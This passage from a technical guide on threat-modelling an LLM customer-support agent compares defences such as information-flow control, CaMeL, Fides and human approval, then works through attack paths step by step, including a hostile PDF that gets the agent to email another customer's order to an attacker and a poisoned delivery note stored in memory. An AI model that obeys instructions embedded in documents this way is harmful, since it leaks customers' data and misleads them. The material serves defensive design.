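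The map also goes out of date whenever a developer adds a tool or changes a handoff. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds per program, so a team could rebuild the map after each change and compare it with the previous version. If someone gives the support assistant a refund tool, the source may change by only one name in a list, but the comparison would show a new path from customers' PDFs to the refund tool.

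## Controls that a framework can enforce

A team that finds a path from a customer's PDF to `send_email` has to decide how to block it. The strongest controls remove the model's ability to take the harmful action. Information-flow control keeps the action available but blocks it when untrusted people may have influenced it, which works only if the labels and policies are correct. Human approval depends on the reviewer paying attention, and security warnings in tool descriptions depend on the model following them.

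### Narrowing what the model can do

Microsoft suggests, as a rule of thumb for designing agents, that a mistake by the model or a prompt injection can make an agent do anything that a user's prompt can. Narrowing reduces the set of possible actions. Five narrowing controls would have the following effects in the support assistant.

| Control | Path it cuts | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
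| Fixed query templates | Customer's message → model-written SQL → orders database | Answers to questions that nobody planned for |
| Typed arguments | PDF → model → free text in a tool argument | Requests that don't fit the fields |
| Restricted credentials | Manipulated request → other customers' orders | Tasks that need wider access, such as comparing orders across customers |
| Destination allowlist | Private data → link or email → attacker's server | Email to new addresses and visits to unlisted sites |
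| Removing tools after the model reads untrusted data | PDF → model → `send_email` | Any task that involves reading a document and then acting |

A shop whose customers mostly ask about deliveries would lose little by using fixed queries, typed arguments, restricted credentials or an allowlist. These controls also don't depend on judging whether a text is malicious.

An allowlist of destinations is safer than a blocklist. The maintainers of Markdownify, the MCP server that fetched any address, fixed it by blocking private network addresses and anything other than HTTP or HTTPS. According to Shi and colleagues, a user then pointed out that the new check came from another project and had the same known bypasses. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repairs to MCP servers and found that 4 left the flaw exploitable.

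Blocking sensitive tools after the model has read untrusted data can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this control with GPT-4o on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. Without any attack, task completion averaged over the benchmark's four settings fell from about 84% to 42%. The drop was largest in the Slack setting, from 93.3% to 20.0%.

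### Information-flow control step by step

That agent was already using a basic form of information-flow control. It works like this:

1. A tool returns data, and the program attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to it.
2. The framework adds the data to the context and combines the labels.
3. The model requests a tool. Under conservative merge, the request and all its arguments take the context's label.
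4. The program compares the label with a policy. For `send_email`, the policy might require that only the shop and the current customer influenced the request, and that the recipient may read everything in the message.
5. The program runs the call, refuses it or asks a person.

Ordinary code does the comparison in step 4, so no wording in a PDF can change how the comparison works. However, once the model has read an untrusted PDF, every later request carries that PDF's label. Xu and colleagues used Sightline to remove about half of the unnecessary labels, but this introduced some misses.

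CaMeL and Fides instead build on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and requests tool calls, but normally doesn't read untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before any outside data arrives. Suppose Ann asks the support assistant to describe the fault in her warranty form and email her the description. The plan might be:

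```
form    = read_upload("warranty.pdf")
summary = quarantined_model("Describe the fault in one sentence", form)
send_email(to=account_email(ann), body=summary)
```

CaMeL runs this plan in its own interpreter, which keeps a label on every value. The quarantined model reads the form on line 2 but can only return a value, so an instruction in the form can't add a fourth line. Before line 3 runs, the interpreter checks the labels on the recipient and the body. If the plan had taken the recipient's address from the form, the interpreter could block the email.

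In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. They paired 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran everything three times.

| Model | Tasks completed without policy checks | Tasks completed with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

These figures are for runs without an attack. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way, but both models show a large drop.

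None of the 588 attack runs that finished with policy checks on succeeded, compared with 5 of 622 with checks off. Separating the plan from the data therefore stopped nearly all the attacks by itself, and the checks stopped the rest but had a major drawback. In about two thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain.

A plan can also undermine the separation. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tool the agent used.

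CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show one using a pattern that Fenton described in 1974, adapted here to the shop:

```
large = True
tmp   = True
if order.total > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp:                large = False
if large:              send_email(...)
```

The order total is private, so the email should not reveal whether it is over 1,000. When the total is over 1,000, line 3 sets `tmp` to false and labels it private. Line 4 then does nothing. Because CaMeL changes a variable's label only when it runs an assignment, `large` stays true and public, so the email goes out and reveals that the total is over 1,000.

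CaMeL has a second gap, outside its interpreter. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code requests another, and CaMeL does not track the information this loop gets from the failure. If an attacker can cause repeated failures, each one can reveal another bit of private data.

### Fides

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the privileged model choose tools one at a time. It hides a tool result only if adding the result would make the context's label stricter. For Ann's request:

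1. `read_upload` returns text that an outside seller may have written. Fides stores the text and shows the privileged model only a name for it, `#form`.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to describe the fault in `#form`. Fides stores the answer as `#summary`.
3. The privileged model requests `send_email`, with Ann's account address as the recipient and `#summary` as the body.
4. Fides fills in the stored text and checks the policy. Only trusted data may influence the choice of tool and the recipient, but the body may contain untrusted text.

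Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text, for instance on whether the form reports a fault. The privileged model can then send a query whose answer must be yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. A policy may allow such an answer because an attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit.

Costa and colleagues attacked the agents using AgentDojo's strongest standard injection, which assumes that the attacker knows the available tools. The undefended agent carried out 152 attacks. Fides carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues judged that none was real. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

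| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Blocks tools after untrusted data | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Fides averages about 50%, which is 8 points above blocking tools but far below the undefended agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over blocking tools grew to 16 points because o1 was better at working with hidden variables. Travel is the exception in the table because its policy lets many tools run after the agent has read untrusted data.

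The attack results depend on Costa and colleagues' labels, which mark a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A shop doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so it has to find its untrusted fields with the writer test and could miss one.

Fides also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover poisoned descriptions like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated. It doesn't stop implicit flows either, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something about the private data that influenced those calls.

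### Replications and successors from 2026

Other systems lose a similar share of tasks when label checks are on. In *SPA* (2026), which also plans before reading data, the checks prevented the only 4 successful attacks in 949 runs but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about half of all trials, typically because a plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces similar rules through a programming language's type system. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without the checks and 8 with them, compared with 7 for CaMeL under the same conditions.

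Better engineering may not recover all of these tasks. TypeGuard's developers write that many of them "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, a user might ask the agent to read a bill and pay it as instructed. An attacker who replaces the bill changes the payment, even though the agent still does exactly what the user asked. Labels show that an outsider influenced the payment whether or not the bill is genuine, so the policy has to either forbid the task or allow it despite the risk.

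Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, accepts some of that risk. Its privileged model can write exceptions into the plan that treat particular outside data as trusted, but it must do so before it reads any outside data. Garby and colleagues have tested Randori only on banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and its checks on, Randori completed 75% of them, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a file that told the agent what to pay. Garby and colleagues also used a proof checker to verify that the interpreter keeps secrets out of public outputs, which rules out leaks like the one through `large`.

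Another option is to give the agent a way to continue after a refusal. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that responds to a blocked call with a list of permitted ways forward, such as completing a missing step or requesting approval. It can also read untrusted text in a temporary copy of the conversation. For a damage claim, the support assistant could start a copy that may return only this:

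```
order_id: whole number from 1 to 999999
damage:   "none", "torn" or "stained"
```

The copy reads the receipt and returns the two values, and the program discards everything else. A hostile receipt can't pass instructions back through those fields, but it can still cause the copy to report an undamaged jacket as torn.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on two benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. On the office-work benchmark, Luna completed 88% of tasks, compared with 35.0% without the suggested ways forward and 56.5% without the temporary copies. No attacks succeeded with either feature removed.

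On the same benchmark, Kravchenko and colleagues' own configurations of Fides let 26% to 35% of attacks through. These rates are weak evidence about Fides in general, because their policies did not include rules that the benchmark tests, such as sending something only once or only to one exact recipient. The shop would need rules like these too, because a trusted label on a refund request doesn't show whether the program has already paid the refund.

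Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current frontier models resist its standard injections without any defence. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a control works with a current model, though the benchmark can still measure how many ordinary tasks a control blocks.

### Harmful content inside an allowed action

CaMeL and Fides can both send Ann an email whose body an attacker influenced. Suppose the seller's warranty form makes the quarantined model write that the warranty is void and that Ann should call a number for help. The recipient is correct, and the policy allows untrusted text in the body, so the email goes out. Costa and colleagues give a milder example, in which an email tricks the quarantined model into producing an empty summary.

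The shop could require the email body to be trusted too, but then the assistant could no longer email summaries of uploaded documents. As a compromise, the shop could remove links and phone numbers from the summary and tell Ann which document it came from, though she could still believe a false statement about her warranty.

### Interfaces that keep origin visible

Information-flow control works only if labels survive when the framework joins or stores text. An interface that kept them might look like this:

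```
passages = index.search(message)             # OutsideText, with writers and readers
context  = join(passages)                    # still OutsideText, labels combined
memory.save(context)                         # saves the labels with the text
prompt   = Prompt(instructions=SHOP_RULES, data=context)
send_email(to=find_address(context), ...)    # refused: outside text chose the recipient
```

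`OutsideText` is a separate type from the developer's instructions, so passing it as `instructions` would raise an error. The model can still confuse the two. The type is useful because the text is still labelled when the program reaches a sink, even after a month in memory.

Microsoft's Agent Framework provides some of these controls through its version of Fides, which is still experimental and has been available in Python since release 1.3.0, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Once the developer adds one configuration object to the agent, the framework labels each item that a tool returns, combines labels automatically, and by default hides untrusted results from the main model.

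The developer still has to label the data sources and mark the dangerous tools:

```
@tool(additional_properties={"accepts_untrusted": False})
async def write_file(path, body): ...
```

In Microsoft's example, a tool without this setting can still run after the model has read an attacker's text, so a developer who forgets the setting on a dangerous tool may leave that tool exposed. Rails has the opposite default and refuses submitted fields until the developer approves them.

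Microsoft's release post from May 2026 also describes unlabelled tool results as trusted by default, while the documentation describes them as untrusted, so a team should set the default explicitly and test it. The documentation gives "internal database" as an example of trusted data, which would be wrong for the delivery notes in the shop's orders.

Hiding untrusted text adds a second model call, and the main model works from summaries instead of the original text. Microsoft provides a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so a team can check how many legitimate calls a policy would stop. APPA lets developers add labels gradually. Data from an unlabelled tool can move through the program, but a sensitive operation that needs the missing label fails unless a trusted function can supply it.

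Typed results would help too, but few MCP tools declare an output format. Only 234 of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues collected do. Developers who want typed results from the others have to define the fields themselves.

The narrower protections in other frameworks, such as LangGraph's strict mode and the OpenAI Agents SDK's approval setting for hosted MCP tools, restrict particular operations but don't track where text came from as it moves from source to sink.

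### Human approval

A person can sometimes judge a request that the program can't. Ann knows where she lives, so she can tell whether a new delivery address is hers. An employee approving refunds is less able to judge if the screen shows only a model's summary, because the attacker's receipt was part of the model's input and could have influenced the summary.

There is little direct evidence on how reliably people review tool requests. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts cause fatigue and that attackers can manipulate reviewers, but they tested neither claim. Kravchenko and colleagues also warn of fatigue, citing Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser security warnings. People in that study clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and about a third of Firefox's. The comparison with tool requests is rough because many of those warnings concerned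 harmless sites, but the study shows that people can ignore most warnings and that the rate can vary greatly between products.

Asking people for approval less often should help. If SPA had asked a person about every plan that its checks blocked, roughly half of all trials would have led to a question. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, which extends Fides by showing the model the labels and policies so it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Prudentia relied less on people and completed more tasks than earlier systems that enforced the same policies. The study measured how much the agent depends on approval, which doesn't show whether people made good approval decisions.

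The program should build the approval screen from the actual arguments, not from the model's description of them. For `send_email`, that means showing the recipient, the full text and whose data influenced the request. Microsoft's version shows the tool's name and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft describes these prompts as coarse.

An approval should also cover only the call the reviewer saw. In APPA, an approval applies once, to one call with its final arguments. If the model changes the amount of an approved refund, the program has to ask for approval again. APPA also limits in advance what each reviewer may approve, so a tired reviewer can't authorise a refund above their limit.

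### Security-aware tool descriptions

Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a much lighter defence for MCP servers that a team can't easily repair. It uses a language model to guess which attacks a tool might allow, based on the tool's name, description and input schema. It then rewrites the description to list the risky arguments and the requests to refuse. Before each call, a reflection step prompts the model to reconsider whether the request is safe.

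The evaluation of SpellSmith used GPT-4o and 792 malicious prompts aimed at 130 tools from 45 servers. The prompts came from known vulnerabilities and used ten existing jailbreak strategies. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about such attacks | 28.41% | 1.52% |
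| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| Warning about the identified vulnerability | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The last figure is one prompt out of 792. Reflection accounts for most of the improvement, since it cut the success rate to 3.16% even with the original descriptions. A warning about the wrong vulnerability worked almost as well as one about the right one, which suggests the descriptions mainly make the model more cautious in general.

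That suspicion could be a problem for ordinary users. The benchmark contains only malicious prompts, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The attacker was always the user, so the results don't show how the defence handles instructions in a PDF or web page. The jailbreak strategies came from earlier work, not from an adaptive search for ways around SpellSmith of the kind Nasr and colleagues ran against other defences.

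Rewritten descriptions may still be useful while a team waits for a fix. On average, maintainers took 37.3 days to fix the MCP server flaws that Shi and colleagues studied, and unfixed flaws had been public for 92.3 days. But a team that controls the application can usually do better by checking the arguments in its own code before sending them to the server.

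## Building the threat model step by step

A team can choose among these controls only after it knows which paths exist in its program. Several published methods help find these paths, and they differ mainly in where the team starts looking.

### What existing methods supply

| Method | Where the team starts | What it would give the shop |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE adapted to LLMs | Each element of the data-flow diagram | Up to six kinds of threat to check at each component |
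| Asset-based analysis | Each thing worth protecting | Reasons to rank one path above another |
| OWASP lists | Known risks | Reminders of attacks the team might not think of |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | Threats that begin in one layer and do harm in another |

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted STRIDE to a health assistant. They drew the LLM as a process because drawing it as a data store would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. But they generally don't analyse components inside a trust boundary. In the support assistant, that approach could skip the orders database, which contains customers' delivery notes.

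*STRIDE-AI* (2026) redefines some of the six STRIDE classes. Tampering includes contaminated training data, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking. A team that read elevation of privilege so narrowly would miss a customer who uses the assistant's authority to redirect somebody else's parcel. The earlier *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) combined STRIDE with DREAD, a scheme for scoring risks. Nagaraja and Bahsi object that this approach doesn't link threats to particular components.

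*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) uses an asset-based method. It reviews 45 sources and links 24 attack variants to assets such as training data and model parameters. A shop that rents its model controls few of those assets, so its own list would begin with customers' order records and the ability to send email in the shop's name.

OWASP, an open-source security community, publishes a list of ten risks for LLM applications and another for agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection tops the 2026 list for LLM applications, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Improper output handling is last. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that this risk fell from fifth place,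 although its scope now explicitly includes displays that fetch URLs automatically.

The ranking rests mainly on a community vote, which OWASP checked against 6,639 classified incidents. It shouldn't set one shop's priorities, because two of the support assistant's four main sinks, the SQL query and the Markdown display, fall under the lowest-ranked risk.

The agentic list, which Giskard (2025) reproduces, includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. If a malicious PDF makes the assistant email somebody's order to a stranger, all three apply. A team that works through the list entry by entry might therefore record the same path three times.

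MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. According to *AAGATE* (2025), a team first assigns each component to one of seven layers, starting with the foundation model. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes this breakdown as useful but notes that it works at the design level and lacks automated threat detection.

### Do they find more real threats?

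There is no good evidence that any of these methods finds more real threats than the others. A fair test would give several teams the same application, with flaws that the researchers know to be exploitable. Each team would use a different method, and the researchers would count the flaws it found and missed, and its false alarms. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) reports that there is no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model.

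The most relevant study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), applied three threat modelling methods to a company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. One was based on STRIDE, another on attacks against datasets, models and inputs, and the third, ThreatFinderAI, on assets. The researchers then sorted the resulting threats into the categories of an earlier OWASP list. Nine of the categories applied to the system.

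The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine categories and missed prompt injection. The other two covered four. None of the three produced a threat under improper output handling or excessive agency, the categories closest to sinks in the method described here. The study measured how much of the list the methods covered, but nobody tested whether the threats were exploitable. Seven of the company's developers preferred ThreatFinderAI, but they had only read a report on the results and had not used the methods.

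Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) compared MAESTRO with STRIDE in *Beyond the Mandate*. They used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets shopping agents pay for things. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model performs a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five system designs. Its output covered 32 of the 48 threats fully or in part and included none that the catalogue lacked.

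This result is weaker evidence for MAESTRO than it seems. The researchers put their effort into the MAESTRO catalogue and then used it as the standard for comparison. They compared it with five automated runs rather than with work by people experienced in STRIDE. Two outside specialists agreed that the 16 missing threats were valid, but nobody checked whether the judging model had missed a match.

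The evidence on STRIDE is limited even for ordinary software. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) notes that Microsoft had published no evidence that checking each element of a diagram is effective. It also cites an experiment that found no significant difference between this approach and checking each interaction. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared the same two approaches but did not count missed threats.

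Following data all the way to a sink therefore matters more than which published method the team chooses. The ten steps below show how to do that, and a team can use STRIDE or the OWASP lists afterwards to look for gaps. Nobody has compared these steps with the published methods either.

### The ten steps

| Step | Input | Output | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope and attackers | The program's purpose and assets | What the model covers, and what each attacker can write and read | Naming "hackers" without stating what they can do |
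| 2. Unroll each framework call | Source code, settings and library documentation | The operations behind each line | Reading only the arguments that the developer wrote |
| 3. List sources | The unrolled calls | The source inventory | One row per database instead of one per set of writers |
| 4. List sinks | The unrolled calls and the assets | Each harmful operation and its worst result | Listing only operations that run code |
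| 5. Mark boundaries | The source inventory | Who may influence and who may read each text | Drawing lines only around servers |
| 6. Connect sources to sinks | Sources, sinks and the default taint rule | A table of source-sink pairs | Deleting a pair because the model ignored the text in a trial |
| 7. Rank paths | The pairs and the attackers | An order of work | Rating the name of an attack instead of the path |
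| 8. Choose controls | The ranked paths | The place where each path stops or narrows | Treating a warning in the prompt as a barrier |
| 9. Write tests | The controls | Automatic checks that fail if a control stops working | Testing only whether the model obeys an attacker |
| 10. Record what remains | The pairs left after step 8 | Accepted risks, with assumptions and owners | Recording a risk without the assumption behind it |

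### Steps 1 and 2: the scope and the hidden work

The scope is the twelve-line support assistant, its saved conversations and its connection to the mail company. It leaves out the model provider's servers and the checkout software, except as a source of text. The shop considers three attackers:

- Ben, a customer, can write messages, upload PDFs and add delivery notes to orders. He can read the assistant's replies to him and try again.
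- An outside seller can write receipts that honest customers upload, but can't see the assistant's replies.
- The mail company, or somebody who has taken over its server, can change tool descriptions and read every email.

The shop trusts the employees who write its help pages. This is a decision that it can revisit, so it belongs in the record.

Next, the team writes down what the framework does behind each line. For five of the lines, the result might be:

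| Line | What happens | What the team notices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The program connects to the mail company's server and downloads its tool names, descriptions and input formats. | The text can change after the team has reviewed it. |
| 8 | The framework sets up storage for the full message list, including tool results. | It stores more than the visible conversation. |
| 10 | The index returns the passages nearest to the question. | It searches every customer's uploads. |
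| 11 | The framework loads the saved conversation, calls the model and runs any tools it requests. | No developer code runs between a tool result and the next model call. |
| 12 | The program converts the reply to HTML, and the browser loads any images. | Displaying a reply can send a request to another server. |

### Steps 3 to 5: sources, sinks and boundaries

The team applies the writer test to each text and fills in the source inventory.

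| Source | Writer | Authentication | Entry component | Persistence | Fields reaching the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message | The customer, or the author of pasted text | Customer login | Agent call, line 11 | As long as the saved conversation | Full text |
| Uploaded PDF | Any customer, or a seller whose document they upload | Login identifies the uploader, not the author | Loader and search, lines 1 and 10 | Until the shop deletes the file and rebuilds the index | Extracted text |
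| Help-centre page | Shop employees | Staff login | Loader and search, lines 1 and 10 | Until the shop rebuilds the index | Page text |
| Order note | Anyone who places an order | None for guest orders | `find_order`, lines 3 to 5 | As long as the order | `delivery_note` |
| Saved state | Everyone whose text entered the earlier conversation | Customer's identifier, with no record of each text's writer | Saved conversations, lines 8 and 11 | Until the shop deletes the conversation | Full message list |
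| Tool description | The mail company | Server certificate | MCP client, line 6 | Until the next connection | Tool names, descriptions and input formats |

A complete inventory would have a seventh row for the confirmation that the mail server returns after each email. The worked example leaves it out to keep the count manageable, but step 8 deals with it.

The team lists four sinks:

| Sink | Where it is | Worst result |
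|---|---|---|
| SQL | Line 5 | An attacker reads or changes any customer's order |
| Email | `send_email`, called during line 11 | A customer's order goes to a stranger, or a fraudulent message goes out in the shop's name |
| Markdown display | Line 12 | An image address carries private data to another server, or a customer believes a false reply |
| Saved state | Lines 8 and 11 | An attacker's text influences a later conversation |

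In step 5, the team marks where one person's text can enter another person's context. The tool description enters every customer's context. A customer's message stays in that customer's conversation, but the shared index can bring a passage from Ben's PDF into Ann's conversation. `find_order` can also bring in other customers' text, because the model may write a query that covers many customers' orders. The saved conversation then keeps whatever came in by either route.

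If a shared store doesn't record who owns each entry, one user can gain access to another's data. In a test system that Aviv and colleagues built, a payment service stored its approvals under a token and a transaction reference but did not record the merchant. One merchant could submit a rival's reference and receive a payment token for the rival's customer. The fix was to record the merchant on every entry and compare it with the authenticated caller. The shop's index needs the same kind of check.

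### Steps 6 and 7: connecting and ranking

Six sources and four sinks make 24 pairs, and the architecture allows data to flow from source to sink in all of them. Data from any source can enter the agent's context, and the default taint rule treats everything the agent then produces as tainted. That output can reach all four sinks, because the agent can pass a question to `find_order`, request an email, write a reply and add to the saved conversation.

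Some of the pairs are easy to miss. An order note can influence SQL even though it comes out of the database, because the note returned by one lookup is in the context when the agent requests another. Saved state can also influence later saved state, because an old message can shape a new reply that the framework then stores.

The shop trusts the writers of its help pages, so none of the three attackers in scope can start the four pairs in that row, which leaves 20 that they can start. The team keeps those four pairs in the table because they would become dangerous if the shop let visitors comment on help pages.

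The team doesn't need to rate all 20 pairs before it starts work. These six paths cover the main differences among the pairs. The ratings are illustrative and run from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Each path's score is its harm rating multiplied by its ease rating.

| Path | Who can start it | Harm | Ease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message → SQL | Any customer | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Uploaded PDF → email | Any customer, if another customer's question matches the PDF | 3 | 2 | 6 |
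| Uploaded PDF → Markdown display | The same | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Order note → saved state → later reply | Anyone who places an order | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tool description → email | The mail company, or an intruder on its server | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Customer message → Markdown display | A customer, mainly on their own screen | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two Markdown paths use the same operation but have different ratings, because only the PDF can easily affect somebody else. In a similar example from *LLM in the Middle* (2025), an attack that wastes a model's tokens became more severe where the attacker no longer needed high privileges.

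A detailed scoring form can help people agree on severity. When Aviv and colleagues gave eight raters such a form, 111 of 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rater's. Raters can still agree on a wrong score, so a team should revise its scores after an incident or a successful test attack.

### Step 8: one control, nine fewer pairs

The highest-ranked path leads to model-written SQL, which the shop replaces with a fixed query that returns only the status of one of the customer's own orders. This removes the SQL column, because nothing in the context can change the query's structure. It also removes the order-note row, because the query no longer returns notes.

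| Source | SQL | Email | Markdown display | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Uploaded PDF | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Help-centre page | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Order note | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Saved state | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Tool description | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |

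The column has six pairs and the row has four, with one in common, so the control removes nine.

The shop next stops giving the model the mail company's tools directly and writes a small function of its own:

```
def email_customer(body, caller):          # the program supplies caller
    result = mail.send(to=caller.account_email, body=body)
    return "sent" if result.ok else "failed"
```

The model now reads the shop's description of `email_customer`, so the mail company's description no longer enters the context. This removes the last three pairs in that row. The function also replaces the mail server's confirmation with one of two words, so the server's text stays out of the context. The shop has to delete `mcp_tools` from line 6 as well, or the model could still call the original `send_email`.

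| Version of the program | Pairs permitted | Pairs an attacker in scope can start |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 20 |
| With the fixed order lookup | 15 | 12 |
| With `email_customer` as well | 12 | 9 |

The number of source-sink pairs is a poor measure of risk. For example, `email_customer` also fixes the recipient, so the model can't email Ann's order to Ben, but the pair from PDF to email remains because a PDF can still influence the email's body.

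Two more controls leave the count at 12 but make the remaining pairs much less useful to an attacker. The search on line 10 returns only help pages and the current customer's uploads. On line 12, after converting the reply to HTML, the program removes all images and any links that it did not create.

### From an uploaded PDF to an outgoing email

In the original program, Ben could use a PDF to obtain Ann's order details:

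1. Ben uploads a PDF that looks like a returns form. It includes text asking the assistant to send order details to his address.
2. Lines 1 and 2 extract the text, split it and add it to the shared index without recording who uploaded it.
3. Ann asks about returning a jacket. Line 10 finds Ben's passage because it is about returns.
4. `prompt.fill` puts the passage into the same prompt as the shop's instructions.
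5. The agent looks up Ann's order, so her details and Ben's text are now in the same context.
6. The model requests `send_email` with Ben's address as the recipient and Ann's order in the body.
7. The framework passes the request to the mail company with the shop's credentials, and the email goes out.

The search filter stops this path at step 3, because Ben's passage isn't among Ann's uploads. If the filter fails, `email_customer` still sends the message to Ann's address at step 6.

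The filter doesn't help when Ann herself uploads a hostile document, such as a receipt from an outside seller. The protection then depends on the assumption that the model has no way to change the email address on Ann's account. If the shop later adds an `update_account` tool, the receipt could lead the model to change the address and then send the email. `email_customer` would work as written, but the order details would go to the seller.

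### From an order note to a later customer's reply

Ben can also reach Ann without uploading anything or logging in:

1. Ben orders a rain jacket as a guest. In the delivery note, he writes that customers should claim refunds for this jacket on a website that he runs.
2. In March, Ann asks whether the jacket usually arrives on time. The agent passes the question to `find_order`, and the second model writes a query covering everybody's orders for that jacket.
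3. The database returns forty rows, including Ben's note. The agent loop adds them to the context.
4. The model ignores the note and answers Ann's question correctly.
5. The framework saves the full message list, including the forty rows, under Ann's identifier.
6. In April, Ann asks for a refund. Line 11 loads the conversation, and the model finds Ben's note about refunds.
7. The model tells Ann to use Ben's website, and line 12 displays the reply.

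A reviewer who read only the March reply would see nothing wrong. Keeping each customer's conversation separate doesn't help either, because Ben's text entered Ann's conversation through the database.

The fixed lookup stops new notes at step 2 but doesn't remove notes the framework has already saved, so the shop also has to delete old `find_order` results from stored conversations when it releases the change.

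This repair assumes that `find_order` never returns text typed by someone outside the shop. A developer could break that assumption by adding `delivery_note` to the query so the assistant can answer questions about deliveries. Limiting the query to Ann's own orders would not be enough if the shop attaches guest orders to accounts by email address, because Ben could place an order under Ann's email address and write the delivery note himself. The status field could cause the same problem if the shop switched to a courier whose drivers type their own status messages.

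### Steps 9 and 10: tests and remaining risks

To test a control, the team can replace the model with a script that always makes the harmful request:

```
def test_model_cannot_choose_recipient():
    agent.model = script("email_customer", to="ben@example.net", body="Order 10482")
    answer(ann, "How do I return a jacket?")
    assert "ben@example.net" not in mail.recipients()
```

The test passes if the program rejects or ignores the extra argument. It gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on finding a prompt that works on a particular model. By contrast, *STRIDE-AI* prescribes Garak, a tool that sends known jailbreak prompts to a model. Garak can show how easily the model can be jailbroken, but a team also needs to know what happens after a jailbreak succeeds.

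Tests for other controls need a marker, such as a nonsense word that appears nowhere else. The search filter test uploads a PDF containing the word from Ben's account, then searches for the word from Ann's account, which should return no passages. The order lookup test places a guest order under Ann's email address with the word in the delivery note. The scripted model then requests that order, and the test checks that the word is absent from both the context and Ann's saved conversation.

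These tests cover only the paths the team has already found. Testers who try to break the assistant may find others, and will find them faster if they can see the design. nccdavid recommends giving testers the architecture documents, the initial prompts, the expected data formats and a contact who knows the system.

The team then records the risks it has decided to accept.

| Remaining risk | Why the shop accepts it | Assumption | Owner |
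|---|---|---|---|
| A seller's receipt puts a false statement in an email or reply to the customer who uploaded it | The assistant has to read receipts to be useful | It can't approve refunds or change accounts | Head of customer support |
| A customer's own earlier text influences later replies | Customers expect to continue old conversations | Each identifier belongs to one person | Application team |
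| The mail company reads every message | The shop needs somebody to deliver its email | The contract restricts what the company may do with the text | Purchasing manager |
| An employee puts harmful text on a help page | The shop trusts its staff | Only staff can write on those pages | Help-centre editor |

Each owner needs to know which assumption they are responsible for. The person who decides to allow comments on help pages probably won't read the assistant's source code, but the decision would let attackers control the source in three more source-sink pairs.

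### When to redo the threat model

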